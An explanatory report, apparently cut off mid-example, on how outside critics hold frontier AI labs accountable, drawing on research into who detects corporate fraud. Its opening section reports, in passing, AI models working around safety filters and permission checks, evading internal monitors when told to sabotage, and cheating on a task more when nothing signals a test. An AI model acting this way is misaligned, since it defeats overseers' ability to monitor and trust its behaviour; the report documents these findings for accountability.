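# How external critics and commentators keep frontier AI labs accountable: lessons from corporate fraud detection

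## What would it mean for outsiders to hold an AI lab accountable?

Frontier AI labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. With each major model, they publish safety claims that cover which dangers they tested for, what they found, and how much risk they think remains. Governments, customers and the public rely on these claims, which the labs write about their own products. Outsiders hold a lab accountable when a false or misleading claim has a fair chance of being discovered and the lab faces consequences if it is.

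In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, reported that the model had sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during use inside the company. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one output from the model. Outsiders could not tell if the true figure were ten times higher. Customers see only their own conversations, and a researcher with a paid account can test the released model but can't see what it did on Anthropic's own tasks. To check the figure, an outsider would need the logs, the rule the monitor used to flag outputs, and an estimate of how many cases the monitor missed. Anthropic holds the logs and the rule, and only Anthropic is in a position to produce the estimate.

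OpenAI's figures raise the same difficulty. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. The numbers aren't suspicious in themselves, and both labs published unflattering findings beside them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to commit sabotage. But the tasks and the flags are OpenAI's own, so readers who believe its numbers are trusting the lab.

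### Detection, publicity, consequence

Holding an AI lab accountable takes three steps. Someone has to detect a gap between what the lab says and what is true, someone has to make that gap public, and a consequence has to follow, such as a correction, a delayed release, a lost contract, a lawsuit or a fine. Each step can fail even when the other two work.

Detection can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is about the lab's 186-page summer risk assessment, points out an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. Anyone who said during those months that the filters were fully in place would have been wrong, but quite possibly sincere.

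Outside assessors cannot alert the public to a problem if the lab can stop them from publishing what they found. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI released classify an assessor's own results from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI has approved several critical-minded reports, but if it refused one, the assessor could not disclose the findings without breaching the contract. A lab may also have this power and not use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic had the right to veto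 the whole review but removed nothing.

Consequences are the least certain of the three, because everyone can know that a lab's claim was wrong without anything changing. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) calls reliable information about AI models close to a necessary condition for governing them well, but far from a sufficient one.

A dispute over Anthropic's pace of research shows how a lab's public account of a finding can differ from its private one. Labs watch for signs that AI is speeding up AI development, because progress could then outpace safeguards. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) compared that wording with the private version of the report, which METR had been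 able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Detection worked because METR had seen the private text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

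Publicity worked only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day with its main conclusions about risk intact, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Within hours, Scripps News reported to a general audience in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

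Four days later, Anthropic released its next model and again judged it to be below the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision, which stood at release, and cited METR's estimate against it.

The August sentence was true on Anthropic's own central estimate, but readers could not learn from it how close that estimate was to two, or how unsure the company was about whether the true figure was above or below two. A lab's statement can therefore give a wrong impression through emphasis or omission even when every word is accurate. US securities law has long barred companies from leaving out an important fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading.

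An earlier exchange between the same two parties went further. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, with changes that an updated review already anticipated. Revising a document is a mild consequence, but outsiders can persuade a lab to do it without a law.

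### Who the outsiders are

An outside critic is anyone not employed by a lab who publicly examines its conduct or claims. Journalists cultivate sources, obtain documents and explain technical findings to people who would never read a system card. Newsletter writers analyze the cards themselves. Mowshowitz goes through each new one section by section, accepting some ratings and disputing others, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* drew attention to a passage about safeguards on work related to building frontier language models, deep in an earlier card. Campaign groups record labs' promises and check their later conduct against them. Academics run experiments on released models and publish their methods so that others can repeat the work.

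Nonprofit evaluators such as METR test models systematically, often before release and with the lab's cooperation, so they are outside reviewers as well as critics. The terms vary. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked unpaid, with access to the model through Anthropic's API and to some company information, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A few reviewers, called embedded evaluators, now work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Governments also have testing bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI works with both.

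### Promises, facts and forecasts

Outsiders have two main kinds of documents to work from. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the reported evaluations in-house. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. These documents contain different kinds of claims, and outsiders have to check each kind differently.

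Labs make promises about what they will do. In the September card, for example, Anthropic wrote, "We commit to regularly evaluate our models against catastrophic risk thresholds". Outsiders can check much of this from public material, by seeing whether a card was released with the model and whether it covers the risks that the framework names. The harder problem is that labs can rewrite their own promises. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board reports that on 25 February 2026 Anthropic largely dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place, a pledge that had been in every version of its framework since 2023. Because a lab can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it before it falls due, anyone tracking promises needs the old versions too.

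A fact concerns what the lab did or saw, such as which capabilities it tested for, how the model scored, or how many cases the monitor caught. Whether outsiders can check a fact depends on what they have access to. If the test and the model are both public, anyone who can pay to run the test can repeat it. But the public can't repeat many of the biological tests on Mythos 5.1, because they used an early "helpful-only" variant without the usual safeguards.

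Reruns also turn up behaviour that a lab's score leaves out. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could cheat on, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a lab could accurately report a low cheating rate and still give a wrong idea of how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

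Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its case about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) on forecasts such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Only a disaster would be strong evidence against that forecast, and a year without one would barely support it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Mowshowitz calls such ratings "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Outsiders can still ask whether the evidence supports a forecast and whether the lab gives the same estimate in private.

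A lab's statements of fact are the closest equivalent to a company's financial statements, the regular accounts of what it earned, owns and owes. Both cover a stated past period and include numbers that someone could check against records. Labs also issue corrections, much as a listed company has to restate its accounts when it finds a serious error. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) amended the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had listed alignment risk as "low" and the body as "very low", and the card described a change in grading that the published scores did not yet reflect.

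Forecasts are more like the profit guidance that executives give investors, and promises are like commitments that a company makes outside its accounts. The categories overlap, since accounts also contain estimates, such as a bank's guess at how many of its loans will go bad. But the facts that labs report lack the shared definitions that company accounts have. Anthropic reported workarounds as a share of monitored completions, while OpenAI reported flags relative to its previous model, so nobody can compare the two.

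### Why corporate fraud, and its vocabulary

This report compares AI accountability with fraud detection because, in both settings, insiders know far more than outsiders and gain if outsiders believe a flattering account. Anderljung and colleagues note that tobacco companies concealed data on the harm from their products for about fifty years, and they expect AI developers to face similar incentives. They also raise a less sinister possibility, that a developer has reasons not to look very hard for its own problems and so remains unaware of them. The comparison does not presume that any lab has committed fraud. Even in finance, most cases that researchers count as corporate fraud are allegations of misconduct or misleading disclosure that led to a large settlement or official action, and most end with no admission of guilt.

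Finance has long had people assigned to check on companies. An auditor is an accounting firm, paid by the company it examines, that gives an opinion on whether the company's financial statements fairly present its position. A securities regulator polices what companies tell investors. In the United States, this is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can demand documents, investigate and bring civil cases. Analysts, many of whom work for banks and brokers, study companies to forecast profits and recommend shares.

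A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and so can profit by being the first to find bad news about the company. In a securities class action, investors sue together, claiming that false or misleading statements inflated the price they paid for their shares.

These arrangements have failed badly at times. Enron, the American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditors had missed or kept quiet about continuing fraud. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this to the auditors' dependence on management, their incentive not to criticise, formulaic auditing standards, and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's reports personally, places auditors of listed companies under a new oversight board, limits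 the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added a financial reward for whistleblowers, who can claim a share of what the SEC collects if their original information leads to a large enough penalty. By then researchers had begun to count who exposes frauds, and found that people with no official duty to look did much of the detecting.

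## Who actually detects corporate fraud?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act before anyone had measured who was catching frauds and who was missing them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), published in the *Journal of Finance*, later examined alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who first brought each one to light. The detailed figures come from the paper's October 2009 draft.

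### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 cases

Nobody keeps a register of corporate frauds, so Dyck and colleagues looked for them in securities class actions. US law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a fraud serious enough to matter to investors is unlikely to surface without one. But many of the suits have no merit, and much of the study's design is an attempt to weed those out.

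A Stanford database held 2,171 class actions for the period. The researchers kept only the 501 suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, because companies that size can pay enough to attract law firms. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed and suits that settled for less than $3 million, a cutoff that earlier research had used to separate frivolous suits from serious ones. They also removed cases in which the alleged wrongdoing was not by management, such as disputes over how banks had allocated shares in new listings. Of the 230 that remained, they dropped 14 in which a company had issued an optimistic forecast that turned out wrong for reasons it could not have foreseen. The final 216 include Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth.

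All 216 cases are allegations. Insurance for directors and officers does not pay out if a court finds the company guilty of securities fraud, so companies settle before a verdict. Dyck and colleagues therefore cannot tell deliberate deception from gross negligence, or even from honest mistakes. They argue that this matters little for studying who noticed the problem.

The sample also covers much more than false accounts. Dyck and colleagues describe one case in which the pharmacy chain CVS allegedly promoted its expansion plans without mentioning that a national shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale them back. In another, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not telling them that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. A later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), classifies 35% of the sample as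 cases like Sotheby's, in which a company did not disclose some other breach of the law.

To find out who detected each alleged fraud, the researchers read roughly 800 news articles per case, from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement. A law student and at least one of the three researchers coded each case independently. All three discussed any case that needed judgement, and a year later they recoded every case without looking at their earlier answers.

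Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the exposure of a fraud, who is often not the person the press remembers. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, reasoning that an insider who supplies details once a scandal is breaking speeds it up but doesn't start it. They credited a newspaper only if its story did not attribute the information to someone else, such as an anonymous employee. A story based on a secret tip that the reporter never mentioned would still count as detection by the media, so the figure for employees is probably too low.

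The researchers checked their coding against share prices. If they had correctly identified when the news got out, investors should have reacted then, and on average a company's shares fell about 20% in the two days around the article. A few collapses inflate that average, and the median fall was no more than about 6% on any single day. Still, there was little unusual movement in the days before the article, which suggests that the researchers had usually found the right date.

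A short seller who finds a fraud wants the news to spread but has good reason to stay anonymous, since the company may sue or cut off access to information. The researchers therefore checked how many shares investors had sold short in the three months before each fraud was exposed. If the number was more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level, they credited short sellers with exposing the fraud, even if someone else had appeared to do so first. This raised the short sellers' count from 5 cases to 22. The rule is generous because investors who expected bad news may have sold short without helping to expose the fraud.

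### The detectors

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues set these aside because they could not tell how many frauds boards stop quietly. The table shows who detected the other 152. It includes employees because they acted outside the company's official channels of control.

| Detector | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size of settlement |
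|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

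The last column weights each fraud by the settlements and fines that followed it. The researchers capped the largest amounts because Enron ($7.4 billion) and the travel and property company Cendant ($9.7 billion) would otherwise have dominated the results. The median case cost $34 million.

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to look for fraud, detected 26 of the 152 cases. Shareholders, analysts and auditors together detected only 42, and banks, lenders and stock exchanges detected none, although some economists expect investors and the people who work on their behalf to do the monitoring because they stand to lose the most. Employees, journalists and industry regulators detected 66, or 43%. Industry regulators here are bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversee a company's products or operations and have no particular duty to its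 investors.

Law firms found only five of the frauds, though every case in the sample led to a lawsuit. Dyck and colleagues point out that lawsuits may still punish companies and make other people's accusations more credible. Of the three steps to accountability, private litigation contributed to the consequences but did very little detection.

Dyck and colleagues concluded in February 2010 that fraud detection in the United States relies on many, often improbable, actors, and that no single type accounts for more than a fifth of cases. They warned other countries that copying the SEC or the class action alone would not reproduce the American system.

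Differences of two or three percentage points between neighbouring rows of the table mean little, but employees have the largest share in each set of figures. The researchers had firm evidence of who the detector was in 112 of the 152 cases. Among these, the share for employees rises to 19%, the share for short sellers falls to 10%, and the rest barely change. In a 2007 working paper, the same researchers reported slightly different shares: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators and 14% for the media.

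The media are the only group whose share rises sharply with the weighting. According to Dyck and colleagues, the median case that journalists exposed cost the company $145.5 million, about four times the figure for all outside detections. They attribute this to journalists' incentives, since a reporter can make a career with a scoop about a famous company but not with an accounting irregularity at an obscure one. Press coverage might also push settlements up, which would explain some of the extra weight, but it is hard to tell with only 20 cases.

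### What inside information is worth

A short seller can make a fortune from a fraud, whereas most employees gain nothing from speaking up and many suffer for it. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees still detect more frauds because they can find out about them more easily. Some people come across evidence in their ordinary work. At Northeast Utilities, an engineer discovered misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. In the Schein Pharmaceutical case, an industry regulator found evidence of securities fraud while using its powers for another purpose. Analysts and short sellers, by contrast, often have to search financial reports and industry trends for something that doesn't fit.

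To measure this, the researchers compared the ten types of detector in the table across the 152 cases and tested which characteristics predicted who detected the fraud. They traced each detector's source of information and found that only employees and auditors had relied mostly on private information from inside the company, so they counted those two groups as having access and the other eight as not having it. Access raised a group's chance of being the detector by 15 percentage points, a financial incentive to expose fraud raised it by 23 points, and a career incentive raised it by 11.5.

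When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by size, the effect of access to information shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the difficulty of gathering information hinders detection in ordinary cases but not when the stakes are high. This would be good news for outside critics of AI labs, who study some of the most closely watched companies and work mostly from public documents.

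But their evidence that insiders' advantage disappears in the biggest cases is weak. The weighted estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with an effect as large as the original one. In another version of the same model, which also accounts for whether a detector had a legal duty to look or was a law firm, the access effect remains large and statistically significant even with the weighting. The measure is also crude, since it compares two groups with eight others that differ from them in many ways. It is fairly safe to say that insiders had an advantage overall, but whether it disappears in the biggest cases is an open question.

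### After the 2002 reforms

The mix of detectors also changed over time. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds that ended before July 2002, when Sarbanes-Oxley became law, with those that ended afterwards. Auditors detected 7 of the 114 earlier cases (6%) and 9 of the 38 later ones (24%). The SEC's share rose from 5% to about 10%, and employees' share fell from 18% to 13%.

The increase in auditors' share of detected frauds is statistically significant. The apparent doubling of the SEC's share is not, and it rests on only six cases before the reform and four after. A group's share can rise simply because others find fewer frauds, but the number auditors found also rose, from seven in roughly six and a half years before the reform to nine in the two and a half years after it.

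Several things had changed for auditors at nearly the same time. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had shown them that missing a fraud could destroy a firm. A new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley limited their other services, required them to evaluate companies' internal controls, and moved the power to hire and fire them from management to independent directors. Dyck and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these changes, and because their data end in 2004, they cannot say whether the improvement lasted. Still, the improvement suggests that an official watchdog with a poor record can get better. Auditors already had access to the books, and they began to find more fraud after their duties, their legal exposure and the people they answered to changed.

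### Patterns in other data

Outsiders play a smaller part in some other collections of cases. In an appendix to an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues report that the company itself was the source in 32% of their class-action cases. That compares with 49% to 58% for corrected accounts collected by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, and 71% for a sample of SEC enforcement cases. The companies in those two samples are much smaller, with median market values of $214 million and $262 million respectively, against about $3.5 billion in the class-action sample. Large companies have more people watching them, and more news coverage that researchers can use to work out who pushed a board into confessing. Outside detection is therefore likely to be most common at prominent companies.

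The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases of occupational fraud, in which people steal from or cheat their own organisation, for example by tampering with payments. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases with victims in 143 countries and territories. The typical scheme ran for 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000, which is tiny compared with losses in the class-action sample.

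Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, according to the trade magazine article *Fraud red flags and losses* (Professional Security, 2026). ACFE attributes 55% of the tips to employees, 21% to customers and 11% to vendors, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds (55% of 43%). The figures were similar in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). Tips accounted for 43% of detections, more than three times as many as the next most common method, and employees supplied 52% of the tips.

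The ACFE surveys support the view that people who come across fraud in their daily work are the best single source of information about it. Customers and suppliers also play a larger role in these surveys than in the class-action study, where they hardly appear. But the victim of occupational fraud is the employer, who usually wants to hear about it, and many organisations run hotlines to receive such reports. An employee who discovers that senior managers are misleading investors may have to report it to those same managers. The high share of frauds detected through tips in the ACFE data therefore does not show that a hotline would work as well against misconduct by senior managers.

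### Frauds that nobody caught

Every figure so far describes frauds that someone caught. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe frauds that nobody discovers, or frauds that a board or an internal control stops before the public hears of them. They also cannot count frauds that managers don't attempt for fear of getting caught. An auditor so thorough that no client dared to cheat would look useless in the table because it would have no detections.

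These shares are subject to selection bias because they cover only detected frauds. If employees find 17% of detected frauds, they may still find a different share of all frauds, or of the ones still hidden. Some kinds of fraud may leave no trace in public documents and involve only people with strong reasons to keep quiet, so they would be missing from the sample.

At least one kind of misconduct was almost entirely missing from the class-action data. During the period studied, many companies backdated their executives' stock options, choosing a past day when the share price was low so that the options were worth more. The practice was not understood until 2005, when the academic Eric Lie published an analysis of the timing of option awards. The lawsuits that followed came too late for the sample. Dyck and colleagues cite later research which found that about 12% of listed companies between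 1996 and 2005 had granted options to chief executives or directors on the day of the month with the lowest share price, though some of those grants fell on that day by luck.

A list of misleading claims by AI labs would have the same weakness. A lab that appears on it often may be less honest than its competitors, or it may publish more and give more outsiders access. Telling these explanations apart would require the detection rate, meaning the share of all cases that come to light.

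### Estimating the detection rate

In their 2023 paper, Dyck and colleagues estimate how many frauds go undetected by studying the clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They soon had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar frauds. Scrutiny of other companies increased less.

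The method is easiest to see with round numbers. Take two groups of 1,000 companies, each with 100 frauds under way. In one group, everyone suddenly looks very hard, and all 100 frauds come to light. In the other, scrutiny stays normal and 30 come to light. The normal detection rate is 30 divided by 100, or 30%. The observer never needs to know the true number of frauds, because it is the same in both groups and cancels out. In general:

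detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of ex-Andersen companies caught

The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at the ex-Andersen companies. If the scrutiny missed some, the method would overstate detection and understate the amount of hidden fraud. For example, if the scrutiny had exposed only 75 of the 100 frauds, the observer would divide 30 by 75 and get 40%, although the true rate was still 30%. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their detection rates as upper limits.

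One study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies on four measures of misconduct. For each measure, it counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and surfaced between then and the end of 2003. It reports a total and a ratio for each measure, from which readers can calculate the number in each group.

| Measure | Ex-Andersen companies caught (of 353) | Other companies caught (of 2,404) | Estimated detection rate |
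|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

For the top row, 14 of 2,404 is 0.58% and 7 of 353 is 1.98%, and dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.29. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor going through the books could plausibly find nearly all the accounting problems but would be unlikely to uncover something like the price-fixing at Sotheby's. Pooling those two measures gives their best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two in three frauds went undetected in normal times.

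Despite Andersen's notorious work for Enron, fraud does not seem to have been more common among its clients. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures, some based on frauds that later surfaced and others on warning signs in the accounts. Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any measure once the researchers allowed for differences in size, debt, profits and industry. The researchers also repeated their main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have worn off. The two groups no longer differed significantly, as one would expect if scrutiny, rather than worse clients, had caused the earlier gap.

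The industry mix is a bigger concern than Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. Andersen had many clients in communications and transport. When they leave that sector out, the estimate for auditor-detected fraud doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 and is no longer statistically different from 1, the value it would take if every fraud came to light. The full sample had only 21 such frauds, so a few companies can change the estimate substantially. The estimate for restated accounts is more robust, hardly changing at 0.36, but a restatement is often much less serious than fraud, and Dyck and colleagues say that this measure does not capture fraud.

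In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged fraud that later surfaced in a class action. Dividing that share by a detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate that roughly 10% were committing fraud, detected or not, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. The interval covers statistical uncertainty in the detection rate but not the choice of which rate to use. Dividing by 0.47, the rate the researchers found for class actions themselves, gives about 7%. They prefer the lower rate because they think 0.47 is too high, for the reason Sotheby's illustrates. On the broader measure of misreporting, 41% of large companies had more than clerical errors in their accounts in an average year, though many of those errors may have been trivial.

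Other methods mostly give higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs, which suggested that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a statistical model of suspicious accounts that gave the same figure. Another model, which covers breaches of accounting rules more generally, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. These studies define misconduct differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but none that Dyck and colleagues cite suggests that most misconduct is detected.

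Fraud costs shareholders money even when it goes undetected, because companies spend money covering it up. Drawing on earlier research, Dyck and colleagues assume that a detected fraud costs shareholders 25% of the company's value and an undetected one about 11%. Applied to the whole US stock market in 2004, these assumptions put the cost of fraud at around $254 billion a year. Complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies about $20 billion. On these figures, the Act would have paid for itself if it had reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, though Dyck and colleagues do not claim to know whether it did.

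## How well do journalists and short sellers detect fraud from outside?

Dyck and colleagues credited someone other than the company's own leadership with exposing 152 frauds. Journalists exposed 20 of these and short sellers exposed 22. Neither group has a duty to look for fraud or a right to see a company's books, and both often start from public documents. Of the groups that detect corporate fraud, these two most resemble the outside critics of AI labs.

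### How often the press gets there first

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, took 263 accounting frauds between 1987 and 2002 that the SEC had already confirmed and searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier allegations. In 75 of the cases (29%), the press alleged wrongdoing before the company or the SEC announced anything, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007).

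Most of those 75 stories repeated what an analyst had written or a lawsuit had revealed. Reporters had investigated for themselves in just over 10% of the 263 cases. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a story contained new information, and hardly moved when it repeated what was already public.

Journalists' original work exposed 20 of 216 frauds, or 9%, if the total includes the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves. That is close to the figure from the class-action data. The two samples overlap in time and probably share some cases, so the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first, but journalists seem to have uncovered about one in ten of the large frauds that came to light in those years.

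A few people did much of this work. *The Wall Street Journal* and its sister news wire published 14 of the 75 early stories. The *San Francisco Chronicle* came second with six. Its columnist Herb Greenberg wrote five of those, and he was the only reporter in the study with more than one. In the mid-1990s, Greenberg saw an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices that gave only a telephone number. When he called, he reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while telling the public that it was performing well.

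Miller's method probably overstates how often journalists detect fraud first. In the early 1990s, an SEC official said that about a third of the agency's leads came from financial journalism. If so, some frauds entered the sample because a newspaper had written about them, while others that no reporter noticed never reached the SEC. Miller also did not count stories that accused honest companies, so his figures don't measure how often journalists were wrong.

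### When a local newspaper closes

A count of detected cases leaves out any misconduct that managers avoid because a reporter might notice it. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) looked for this deterrent effect by studying what companies did after their local newspaper closed.

The study covered 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as workplace safety and pollution, from 2000 to 2017. The violations occurred at 10,647 factories, shops and other sites belonging to 1,383 listed companies. Because local newspapers closed at different times between 2003 and 2015, the researchers could compare the change at sites that had just lost a newspaper with the change over the same period at sites that had not, including other sites of the same company. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

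Heese and colleagues tested whether economic decline explained the increase in misconduct, since it might both close a town's newspaper and lead its factories to cut corners to save money. The increase was concentrated at large companies and those with heavy local coverage, although less prominent companies in the same county faced the same economy. It was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper before the closure. Finally, the researchers examined closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers in one area after another but had no obvious direct effect on safety or pollution at local factories. Misconduct also increased after those closures.

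These checks make economic decline an unlikely explanation. The data include only violations that an agency caught and penalised, so if closures also made violations harder to catch, the true increase was larger. Penalties rose much more than the number of violations, which suggests that the main change was that violations became more serious.

The result surprised some researchers because local newspapers have good reasons to go easy on local companies. They earn around 60% of their revenue from advertising, and their readers may work for those companies. Heese and colleagues cite Gurun and Butler, who found that local newspapers slant coverage in favour of local firms. But according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*, Miller found no evidence that advertising influenced how the publications he studied covered companies that had broken the rules, though he did find a clear bias in which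 types of company they chose to scrutinise.

Journalists interviewed for *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies can partly replace the scrutiny lost when a local paper closes. That fits the finding that closures mattered most where no other newspaper remained.

### What follows a scoop

Reporters who expose a fraud seem to benefit from doing so. Dyck and colleagues compared the careers of 17 journalists who had broken fraud stories with those of 154 others who held the same position at the same publication at the time. A journalism expert then classified each later job as a promotion, a demotion or neither.

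| Outcome | Broke a fraud story | Comparable journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted within one year | 18% | 10% |
| Demoted within one year | 0% | 12% |
| Promoted within three years | 24% | 22% |
| Demoted within three years | 6% | 26% |

Dyck and colleagues conclude that journalists who uncovered frauds were more likely to find a better job. But after three years, promotion rates were almost the same, and nearly all the difference came from demotions. The first group had only 17 people, so 18% of it is three journalists. Good reporters may also be more likely both to find frauds and to keep their positions. The evidence is consistent with a scoop helping a journalist's career, but it is weak.

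Most of the scoops came from famous publications. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* published 10 of the 11 in daily news outlets, and *Business Week* and *Fortune* published five of the six in magazines. Perhaps readers believe such an accusation only from a publication they already trust. Dyck and colleagues also suggest that only an established publication can afford to lose an advertiser, or that insiders take secret tips to the best-known reporters.

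A prominent story can also affect which companies are sued. During the scandal over backdated stock options, *The Wall Street Journal* named some of the companies with suspicious option grants but not others. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) found that lawyers were less likely to sue companies the newspaper had not named, even when their grants looked just as suspicious. Companies it discussed in detail were more likely to be sued than those it mentioned briefly, largely because the longer articles contained new information. The lawyers apparently relied on the newspaper's judgement of which grants were legally dubious.

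### How a short report makes money

Activist short sellers bet that a company's share price will fall, then publish the case against it. Most short sellers say nothing in public about the companies they bet against.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and a short seller suspects that the company is inventing customers. She spends $200,000 on research, then borrows 100,000 shares from a broker at a fee of 3% a year and sells them for $5 million. She publishes her report, and a month later she buys 100,000 shares in the market and returns them to the broker. The fee for the month is $12,500, so research and borrowing cost her $212,500 in total.

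| Share price when she buys back | Cost of 100,000 shares | Profit or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $4 million | $787,500 profit |
| $50 | $5 million | $212,500 loss |
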